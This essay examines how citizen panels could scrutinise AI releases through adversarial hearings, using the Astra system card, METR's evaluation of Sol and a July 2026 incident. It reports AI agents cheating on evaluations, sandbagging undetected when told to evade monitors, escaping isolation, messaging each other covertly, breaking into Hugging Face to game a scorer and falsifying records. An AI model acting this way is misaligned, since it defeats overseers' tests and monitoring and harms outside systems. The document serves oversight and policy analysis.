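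OpenAI had reasonable grounds for the change. In one of the retired tests, a label in the software revealed how many correct answers each question had, and some intermediate versions of the model detected it. The three new tests use unpublished laboratory data, which prevents a model from having seen the answers in training but also keeps outsiders from rerunning the tests. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult.

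A critic who has only the card can still ask useful questions about these thresholds. On the test that OpenAI kept, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, so a threshold 12 per cent lower would have changed the result. The gap was much wider on one of the new tests, where Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. The critic could ask what the 14 experts had recommended, how far they disagreed, and whether OpenAI would have called the model Critical if it had crossed just one of the four thresholds.

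### One set of runs, three estimates

METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results, METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

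Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
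|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way a tester scores cheating can change the result substantially. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50 per cent, or three out of six. Sol often cheated on the long tasks that are most informative, so discarding its cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of those tasks.

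None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. A panel worried about dangerous behaviour might care more about the cheating than the score.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation therefore depended partly on evidence from the developer where its own measurement failed. A cross-examiner could ask METR's witness which scores these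 were and whether METR had been able to check them.

She could ask these questions without special access, because METR published all three estimates. If it had published only the first, readers would have seen 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and would not have known that another rule gave nearly seven working weeks.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in one of its biology tests, where Astra refused to answer many of the 60 questions. Astra scored 63.33 per cent if refusals counted as wrong, which was below the threshold of 80 per cent, and 90 per cent if they counted as right. These percentages imply about 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. SecureBio excludes refused questions in its own tests, which would give a score of about 86 per cent here. OpenAI used the highest figure because a model trained to refuse may be able to answer questions that it refuses. This rule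 made Astra look most dangerous, so an opponent would have been wrong to assume that every choice favoured the company.

A reader must compare METR's June report with the September card to see a harder problem of interpretation. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI then reported that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection.

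Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that the monitors detect less of what it does. OpenAI prefers the first explanation and points out that the evasion happened mostly when OpenAI told the model to evade. A critic could argue for the second before the panel using only public documents, but she would need to test the model and the monitor herself to find out which is right.

### What came out about the July incident

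In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave messages for each other.

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company reported that autonomous AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but it did not know which model they used. It could reconstruct what the agents had done to its systems from a log of more than 17,000 events, but could not tell from the log why they had done it.

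OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. It said that all the evidence suggested the models had been trying to find solutions to the test, and had taken them from Hugging Face's database.

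Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. On 28 July OpenAI added that the more capable of the models was an internal research prototype and that its agents had also used four accounts on other services during the incident. Hugging Face published a 23-page report the next day, while OpenAI's update had seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026).

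Two much longer reports appeared on 26 August. One was by OpenAI, which summarises it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance, and the company resumed its cyber tests after repairs. Learning this required asking staff what they had noticed and whom they had told, because no outside test of a finished model could have revealed it.

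The other report came from two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The three investigators also disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the motive. They concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

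OpenAI's August account differs slightly from theirs. It still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but adds that many agents carried on for days after they had the right answer because they were thinking about the scorer. The difference matters to a panel because an agent that steals answers makes one test score unreliable, while an agent that tries to deceive the scorer may also interfere with the records that everyone else depends on. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, although all the cases were small trials.

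The incident also weakens a reassurance METR gave a month earlier. On 26 June, METR called OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models a positive sign because it had revealed bad behaviour. OpenAI's later timeline shows that agents had been using an unauthorised message board since May and gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June. METR was discussing Sol, and a different model caused most of the trouble, so the incident does not refute METR's evaluation. But it supports METR's caution that pre-release tests can't validate a developer's monitoring without deep access to internal systems.

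Forlini noted that OpenAI had still not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one intended method and warned that it would fail if it used another. A critic with only OpenAI's report could have suggested that careless instructions caused the attack, with no way to learn that this was probably wrong.

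### What the investigators could see

METR has listed what a full independent investigation would need, according to The Decoder. The August investigation met some of these requirements.

| Access that METR considers necessary | What the August investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
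| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they would examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it.

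The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and they expanded and revised their report significantly as the new material arrived. A report based only on the first set would have been different, though nobody suggests that OpenAI picked that set to mislead them.

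They also tested whether the larger set was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From the matches they concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, so the check was not fully independent. But 24 citizens could understand it, and a critic could use the same method to check a list of safety tests, for instance by comparing it with records of the computing time the company used for testing.

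Wijk and colleagues also depended on one of the two models they were investigating. Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, with about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. They caught Sol making errors and taking the side of the agents it was describing, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them. A panel's critic would face the same difficulty with far less money and time.

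### Who decided that Astra was safe enough

OpenAI released Astra after concluding that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. This assessment was more severe than that of Irregular, one of its outside testers. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did succeed against hardened software in tests that OpenAI's own experts had supervised. The experts reasonably withheld the product names because the flaws might still be unpatched, but this means outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

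OpenAI did not decide whether to release the model based on the Critical finding alone. It wrote that its safeguards had to cover both people using the model for attacks and the model taking harmful action on its own. It then judged its safeguards good enough by a standard it had set itself, as it later did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A critic could accept every number in the card and still argue that the benefit to people who repair software does not justify the remaining danger to hospitals or banks. But to estimate that danger, she would need to know how often the safeguards fail, and for that she depends on OpenAI's tests or her own access.

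### Questions a critic could check

An opponent can find some discrepancies by reading the published documents carefully. In August, OpenAI said the cyber test at the centre of the incident had 898 tasks, but the September card gives 869. OpenAI had moved to an updated version by then, which may explain the difference, and the safety argument does not depend on those 29 tasks. It is still fair to ask whether the old and new scores are comparable, and a layperson can follow that question as easily as the one about Mr X's height. Other questions cannot be answered from the published documents alone.

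| Question for the developer's witness | What a critic would need to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Have you changed the tests or thresholds since the last model? | Successive system cards |
| Does the result depend on how you count cheating or refusals? | Scores under each rule, or the raw results |
| Would the model behave differently in another test? | Access to the model, sometimes without its safeguards |
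| Did you run any tests that you left out? | Test logs and staff who know what the company ran |
| When did someone first notice the problem? | Internal messages and interviews |
| Did the training encourage this behaviour? | Training data and records |

Anyone can test the public version of a model after its release, but that is too late for a panel that has to decide on the release. The public version also has its safeguards switched on, so a critic could not use it to repeat a test like AISI's. Release does not make logs, messages or staff available.

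### Routes to the records

Most outside access has depended on the developer's consent. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, although that work has gone quite deep. By July 2026, AISI had tried to defeat frontier companies' internal monitors and published early lessons. A developer can grant such access to a government institute it trusts and refuse it to a critic who wants to stop a release.

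In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen, so she would know about any result the company later left out. She would also have more than six days. But she could help a lay panel only if she were free to tell it what she had seen. Under terms like METR's, the company could stop her from sharing conclusions that depended on non-public information.

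The White House accord of 29 September has a similar weakness. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who reports to a company's board may find a hidden test result, but a panel would learn of it only if the board or the auditor chose to publish it.

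Illinois has made audits compulsory starting in 2028, which is too late for decisions about the models of 2026 and 2027. How useful the audits are to a panel will depend on how much of each one the public can read.

The European Commission has the strongest power of the four. Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and can fine companies that refuse. These powers come close to the compulsory disclosure a critic would want, but only the Commission can use them, and the Act protects the confidentiality of what it receives. Unless the Commission published its findings, a citizens' panel might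 know that a regulator had seen the missing test results without knowing what they were.

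## What an adversarial hearing on an AI release would require

On 5 October 2026, representatives of four AI developers testified under oath before the New York City Council. So did three former researchers who think the industry is dangerously reckless. The council members were lay deciders, because they were considering ten AI bills and voters had not elected them for their knowledge of AI. They could not approve or refuse a particular model, but the hearing shows how laypeople fare when they question developers without an opposing advocate.

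### The New York hearing

Meta agreed early to attend the council's hearing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted only after the office of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*. SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the Grok chatbot, ignored the council's requests. After the council issued a subpoena, the company replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The council then threatened to go to court, and SpaceX sent a witness, who appeared by video on 16 October. Mazur had found that organisers of science courts always had to press one side to take part, but those organisers could not subpoena anyone.

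The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* lists four company witnesses, all of whom appeared by video. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The other three, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta, worked on policy. Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, testified in the chamber. Two other researchers, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, joined remotely.

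Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer said she did not know whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent and did not think it mattered, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Friend said science could not yet support precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks, and Cahill did not want to be imprecise. Graham said Anthropic publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are, according to Diario Libre's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026).

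Refusing to give a number can be honest, and Friend's answer was close to what Weinberg wanted from scientists, an admission of where their knowledge ends. But Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. An opposing advocate could have asked to see that case for the models OpenAI already sells. She could also have read out the company's statement from the month before that rigorous safety cases are still an aspiration, and asked Graham what figures Anthropic's reports gave and how the company had arrived at them.

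Menin also asked the four to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to Diario Libre, none made an unequivocal promise. Dwyer said that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, which leaves the judgement with OpenAI. The companies gave no direct answer about their legal liability if a model causes a death or serious financial harm, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report.

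Dwyer could not answer some questions. Dugan reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that when a council member asked about OpenAI's dismissal of researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason. An oath deters a witness from lying, but it does not help if the company sends someone who does not know the answer.

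The SpaceX hearing on 16 October produced a more useful exchange. The company's witness described its focus on safety. Devin Kim, a former employee, had told the council that the company considered tasteful nudes acceptable. Menin said she had seen Grok produce sexualised images with her own face within seconds. El Diario NY's *Nueva York exige respuestas claras a SpaceX ante los riesgos* (2026) reports that she found the company's testimony not credible. A layperson could check this claim because the product was public and the failure was visible. Menin could not have checked in the same way whether a model helps an expert design a pathogen.

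The format gave critics no chance to question the companies. In the exchanges that Dugan and the other reporters describe, council members asked the questions and the former researchers testified. The organisers had scheduled 14 panels, each with several witnesses, and the hearing lasted nearly ten hours, or about 43 minutes per panel, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. The companies chose their own representatives, and neither side had to respond to a list of the other's factual claims. The subpoena to SpaceX required someone to testify, and the press accounts mention no demand for test records.

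The questioners also had a stake in the result. Menin sponsored some of the bills and said before the hearing that the council needed to pass them. Pamuk told Undark that politicians have their own agendas and pick the science that suits them, which is partly why she wants scientists to face one another directly. A council member who supports a bill has little reason to ask Coxon what evidence would change his mind.

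### Citizen panels on AI without opposing advocates

A panel of citizens would have no bills to defend. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 people, chosen at random to represent the country, who would serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions" for AI models, which are documents that set out the values and instructions a developer trains a model to follow. Developers could ignore the council's choices but would then lose federal contracts that require one of the three.

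The candidates would come from developers, research organisations and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. The citizens would be briefed on AI for three months before choosing. Experts in government and industry would compile the briefing material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would probably help compile and vet it. CAISI would also analyse each candidate and test how models trained on it behave.

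This plan takes one value judgement away from developers by letting citizens choose the principles. But the industry would help teach the citizens what they need to know, and CAISI would supply nearly everything they learned about how the models behaved. Frazier describes CAISI's analysis as objective, but in his sketch of the procedure nobody has the job of challenging it. A constitution that reads well may have little effect on a model in unusual situations, and a critic who wanted a different constitution would have a reason to look for those situations.

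*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues for a similar division of labour, in which the public defines values and priorities and experts put them into practice. It lists several existing efforts, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah, but does not describe opposing advocates in any of them. In a release decision, this division would leave the hardest question, whether a safeguard works, to the experts, because it is a matter of implementation.

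Pamuk's court has opposing scientists and citizen judges, but she designed it for science policy in general. A hearing on an AI release would have to combine her panel with Kantrowitz's exchange of statements and a court of law's power to obtain records.

### A hypothetical release

In a hypothetical case, a law forbids the wide release of a very capable model until a panel of 24 citizens has approved it. A developer has finished such a model, Juniper, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer wants to sell Juniper to everyone and reports that its safeguards block nearly all attempts at misuse. A public body runs the hearing, and a neutral referee settles disputes about procedure.

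| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The referee settles the question, and the public body appoints the critics |
| 2–4 | The company hands over its records, and the critics test the model |
| 5 | The two sides exchange factual statements |
| 6 | The panel hears the case for four days and votes on the fifth |

The hearing first needs questions that evidence can settle. "Is Juniper safe?" is not one, and asking it would repeat the problem Mazur met in Syracuse. The panel should have a short list of factual questions and a separate choice between at least three outcomes, such as wide release, release to vetted security professionals, or a delay for specified tests. This reduces dependence on the developer to interpret results and weigh risk against benefit, because the company no longer sets the standard of success.

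The referee would also have to make the company replace "nearly all" with a number. Suppose it claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 serious attempts at misuse succeed. A tester would need roughly 3,000 attempts without a success to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, because if the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, she would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. After 300 attempts without a success, the rate could still be close to 1 in 100. The panel could then ask how many attempts the company made. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers, and 3,000 versions of one trick would not meet those assumptions.

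Whoever words the question could defeat this step, for instance by offering only a choice between wide release and a permanent ban. Both sides should therefore propose wordings and see each other's. The jurors should be able to add an outcome after the first day of evidence.

### Choosing and paying the critics

The company would choose its own advocate. Groups that wanted to argue against wide release would apply to the public body, as they would have applied to Kantrowitz's task force. A specialist team could tell the panel which tests were missing and offer another interpretation of the company's results, so the panel would rely less on the company's choice and reading of tests.

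One objection is that most people with the necessary knowledge have ties to developers. All three former researchers who testified in New York had worked for one, and Coxon had worked for two. Such people may own shares in a developer, hope to work for one again, or be angry with a former employer. But they know how a company runs its tests and where it keeps the results, which an outsider may not. Excluding everyone with past ties would leave the panel with less informed critics.

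A better rule would exclude people with a current financial interest in any developer and make the rest declare their past ties. The critics could then be one former employee and three specialists from neighbouring fields such as computer security and statistics. The company's advocate could question the critics about their ties, and the critics could question the company's witnesses about salaries and shares. Jurors could use the answers to decide whose claims to examine more carefully, but not to determine which claims are false.

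Critics also have less money than the company. The public body could pay them from a fee that every company pays when it applies for a release. At $6,000 a week each, four people would cost $144,000 for six weeks. Computing could cost more, since the three outsiders who investigated the July incident used about $400,000 of credit to analyse transcripts. The fee would have to cover both, and the company should not control how the critics spend it.

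Under Dewatripont and Tirole's model, it makes sense to pay an advocate only if her side wins, because nobody can verify how hard she searched. In front of a lay panel, this would also reward her for misleading the jurors. Since the referee could verify some discoveries, such as an unreported test or a wrong figure, the public body could pay the critics a fixed fee plus a bonus for each serious error or omission the referee confirms. The referee would need to define "serious" strictly, or the critics would spend their time on trivial errors. The company's witnesses should face a penalty for the same serious errors and omissions.

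The critics may also have weaker tools. The company can use its best system to prepare witnesses and draft replies, and AI models have already out-persuaded expert debaters in text conversations. The public body should give the critics a capable model from another developer, and the referee should give both sides the same number of words and the same time to reply. The company would still have the advantage of having used Juniper for months. The critics would partly catch up during the three weeks of testing if they could use Juniper without its safeguards in a secure facility.

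A government that wanted the release could defeat the purpose of the hearing by appointing a weak team of critics. Publishing every application, with the reasons for the choice, would at least let outsiders see which critics it had turned down.

### Obtaining the records

Compulsory disclosure is needed because the developer chooses which results to report. Before week 2, the developer would have to give the critics a log of every safety test it ran on Juniper, including those it abandoned, with dates, settings and raw results. It would also have to hand over its internal messages about any disputed result.

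The critics could check whether the company had left anything out of the log by taking a random sample of the computing jobs it ran during development and looking for each safety test in the log. This would catch careless or widespread omission much more reliably than one deliberate deletion. If 5 per cent of the test runs were missing from the log, a random sample of 20 test runs would include at least one missing run about 64 per cent of the time, and a sample of 100 would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. But if the company had hidden a single decisive run among 1,000, a sample of 100 would include it only 10 per cent of the time.

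To uncover the single hidden run, the critics would probably need someone who knew about it. One of the New York bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies. The hearing could adopt this rule and also let the critics summon named employees. Dwyer's answer about the dismissed researchers shows why the company should not choose every witness. The critics should be able to call the person who ran a test, even if she is a less polished speaker than the company's head of policy.

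Small fines and slow court orders could both defeat disclosure. A fine may be cheaper than compliance. Another New York bill, which would require outside validation of AI models and a way for a person to shut them down, sets civil fines of up to $25,000, according to ABC Color's *El Concejo de Nueva York sienta a OpenAI, Google y Meta* (2026). A large developer would hardly notice such a sum. SpaceX testified 11 days after the hearing it had missed, and a similar delay would use up a quarter of Juniper's six weeks. The law could avoid both problems by stopping the clock until the company complied. The company would then lose time by holding records back, as Searle did while the FDA checked its aspartame studies.

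Secrecy is harder to deal with. Some records would contain working attacks on unpatched software, which the 24 citizens on the jury should not hear. Critics and the referee could have security clearance, and the two sides could agree on a summary for the jurors. If the sides disagreed about what the secret material showed, the referee would have to describe the disagreement, and the jurors would depend on her account.

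A company might also run fewer tests to avoid creating damaging records, the drawback of forced disclosure that Henry identified. The public body could respond by requiring a set list of tests, which the critics could add to. It would need to revise the list often, because developers retire tests that become too easy for their models.

### Statements, questions and the verdict

In week 5, each side would submit at most 12 factual claims, and the other side would accept or contest each one. Without the limit, a company could use a good AI system to produce hundreds. This step mainly reduces dependence on the developer's interpretation by separating what a test measured from what the result means.

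OpenAI's and AISI's opposite results for Astra would have suited such an exchange. Both sides could have accepted that AISI tested the model with its cyber classifiers switched off. The hearing would then have been left with the narrower question of how often the classifiers would have stopped the attack.

An agreed claim can also be wrong, as the one about the hamburger was at the aspartame board. The referee should publish the agreed claims a few days before the hearing so that specialists on neither team can correct them.

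The critics would then cross-examine the company's witnesses. The company says that Juniper's safeguards blocked all but 2 of 4,000 attempts, so a critic might ask who made the attempts. If a witness answers that company staff made 3,900 of them with an automated program, the critic can ask how many different methods the program used. If it used six, the jurors can see that the test was much smaller than the figure of 4,000 suggests. They can follow this without training in computer security, as long as someone knows to ask about the program.

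The company would question the critics in turn. It might ask whether they bypassed the safeguards by giving the model access that no customer would have, much as OpenAI pointed to the live internet access in AISI's cyber tests. A critic who has exaggerated should lose credibility. Cross-examination fails if witnesses win because they speak well, or if one side makes more claims than the other can answer. Fixed speaking times and written claims reduce these dangers, although a confident witness will still have an advantage.

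After the advocates finish with a witness, the jurors would submit written questions, as in Arizona's courts. The referee could reject a question only for a stated reason. Both sides would answer the rest, which would help the jurors clear up their misunderstandings and compare the two accounts. The public body should recruit jurors with different initial views of AI, so that both sides face hard questions. The referee should keep a public list of unanswered questions. In New York, Menin had to describe the gaps in the testimony herself, and a company can dismiss a politician's description as partisan.

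Each juror would privately record which contested claims she believes and how confident she is, both before and after the jury discusses the case, and then vote on the outcome. The records would separate doubts about the safeguards from objections to the remaining risk. Citizens would weigh risk against benefit at this step, so the company could no longer decide alone, for example, how much danger to hospitals is worth accepting for faster repairs to everyone's software.

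The voting rule matters a great deal. Assume for simplicity that Juniper is either safe or dangerous, and that each of the 24 jurors independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting correctly on wide release.

| Votes needed for wide release | Chance of approving a safe model | Chance of approving a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 24 | 79% | 11% |
| 16 of 24 | 33% | 0.8% |

The stricter rule prevents most dangerous releases but also blocks two-thirds of safe ones. A law that puts the burden of proof on the developer implies a similar rule, and legislators should know how many safe releases it could block. Real jurors would not vote independently, because they hear the same witnesses and talk to one another. If a misleading witness convinced most of them, both rules would fail far more often than the table shows.

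### False balance and the missing third position

Giving two advocates equal time can make experts look evenly divided when most of them agree. If 95 of 100 independent specialists thought Juniper's safeguards were sound, the hearing would still present one team on each side. Pamuk replies that an audience can see how far a disagreement extends, but this helps only if the advocates concede the points they should.

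The referee could also give the jurors evidence of what Goldman calls the agreement of further experts. Before the hearing, she would ask specialists outside both teams to assess the contested claims separately. She would then tell the jurors how many supported each claim, and how many had seen the records rather than only the system card. False balance also does less damage to safety when the company must prove its case, because the jurors only have to decide whether the company's evidence is enough, not whether the critics are right. It may instead delay useful models by giving weak objections too much weight.

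A hearing with two sides can also leave out a third position. The company may argue for wide release and the critics for release only to vetted customers, while another group thinks the danger lies in how the company uses Juniper internally. Neither advocate has a reason to raise this. The New York hearing, with 14 panels, had more room for such positions than a contest between two advocates would. A good compromise would give one morning to outside groups, each of which must first show the referee that its main claim is on neither side's list. This would lengthen the hearing, and the referee could still exclude a group whose point she did not understand.

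### Hearing time and release time

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks later, on 3 September. A six-week hearing would take more than half that time, and OpenAI might have changed the model before the panel voted.

Much of the hearing could overlap with work the company has to do anyway. The critics could begin when the company starts its final tests and receive the log of results daily. The law could require a hearing only for models that pass a stated level of capability, and let small updates rely on the previous verdict. To stop a company from splitting one large release into small updates, the referee would compare each update with the version the panel approved, not the previous update.

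A hearing would still cause some delay, which could do harm. Dwyer told the New York council that OpenAI wants as many people as possible to benefit from the technology, and hospitals that could have used Juniper to repair their software would have to wait. But delay can also produce evidence, as it did when Searle commissioned clinical studies in response to its critics. Letting the panel approve release to vetted professionals in the meantime would reduce the harm without giving up the hearing.

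A country that holds such hearings might also fall behind one that does not. When Menin asked how to balance safety against competition with China, Turner replied that AI that does not share its developers' aims would be everyone's adversary, and might one day be more powerful than China. That is a reason to care about the danger, but it doesn't show that a hearing in one country would reduce the danger if developers elsewhere carried on. The objection about competition applies to any rule that slows a release, including rules that rely only on experts.

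A release hearing also has no good way to address harm that a model causes before its release. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a hearing would have come too late. Requiring a hearing before every large internal test would be far too slow, so someone already inside the company would have to watch for that danger.

### A neutral panel or an independent evaluator

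A neutral expert panel would be simpler than a contest between advocates. Five specialists could read Juniper's records and question the company, much as the aspartame board did. They would already understand the biology or computer security and would be harder to impress with 4,000 nearly identical attempts. Thibaut and Walker wanted a disinterested third party of this kind for disputes about truth, and both FDA boards were willing to find a manufacturer's evidence inadequate.

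Jurors could get a different kind of help from an independent evaluator who reports directly to them. She would work inside the company during development, run her own tests and testify about what she found. She would need to be free to speak without company control, a freedom that METR and the July investigators did not fully have.

| What the jurors depend on the developer for | Hearing with opposing advocates | Neutral expert panel | Independent evaluator |
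|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Critics name missing tests and run some in three weeks | Experts can ask for more tests, but gain little by looking for trouble | She can run her own tests for months |
| Results reported | Critics search the records with a reason to find omissions | Depends on whether the experts can demand records | She sees results as the company produces them |
| Interpretation | Jurors hear two accounts and see each attacked | Jurors receive one account from people who understand it | Jurors receive one account from her |
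| Risk against benefit | Jurors decide | Experts decide, or their advice strongly shapes the decision | Jurors decide |

Of the three, the neutral panel works best when the records are complete and the dispute is purely technical. It is weaker when someone has to suspect that a record is missing, because its members gain nothing from a discovery that prolongs their work. If they publish only an agreed report, they may also hide a disagreement that would have mattered to the 24 citizens.

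For tests and results, the evaluator would probably contribute more than the critics could, because she would have been present when the company decided to drop a test, while they would have only three weeks with a log. But jurors would then depend on her interpretation instead of the company's. After a year in the same building she might come to share the company's assumptions, and she might make mistakes, as AISI's cyber tests suggest a careful institution can. Someone besides the company should question her in front of the jurors, because the company would question only the findings it disliked.

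The evaluator and the advocates therefore work better together. The evaluator would give both sides the same evidence, and each side would have a reason to challenge her conclusions. This would be cheaper than paying critics to repeat her work and much closer to the AI debate experiments, in which both debaters could read the whole story. If a government could afford only one for its first hearing, the evaluator would be the better choice, provided she was free to speak, because advocates need evidence to work from.

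This ranking is a judgement from indirect evidence. Researchers could test it using factual disputes about older models that later records have settled, giving each dispute to separate panels under the three procedures. Each procedure would need about 350 independent verdicts to have an 80 per cent chance, the usual standard, of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy. Jurors on the same panel influence each other, so 350 jurors would not be enough. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 between their verdicts, each procedure would need nearly 50 panels of 24 jurors.
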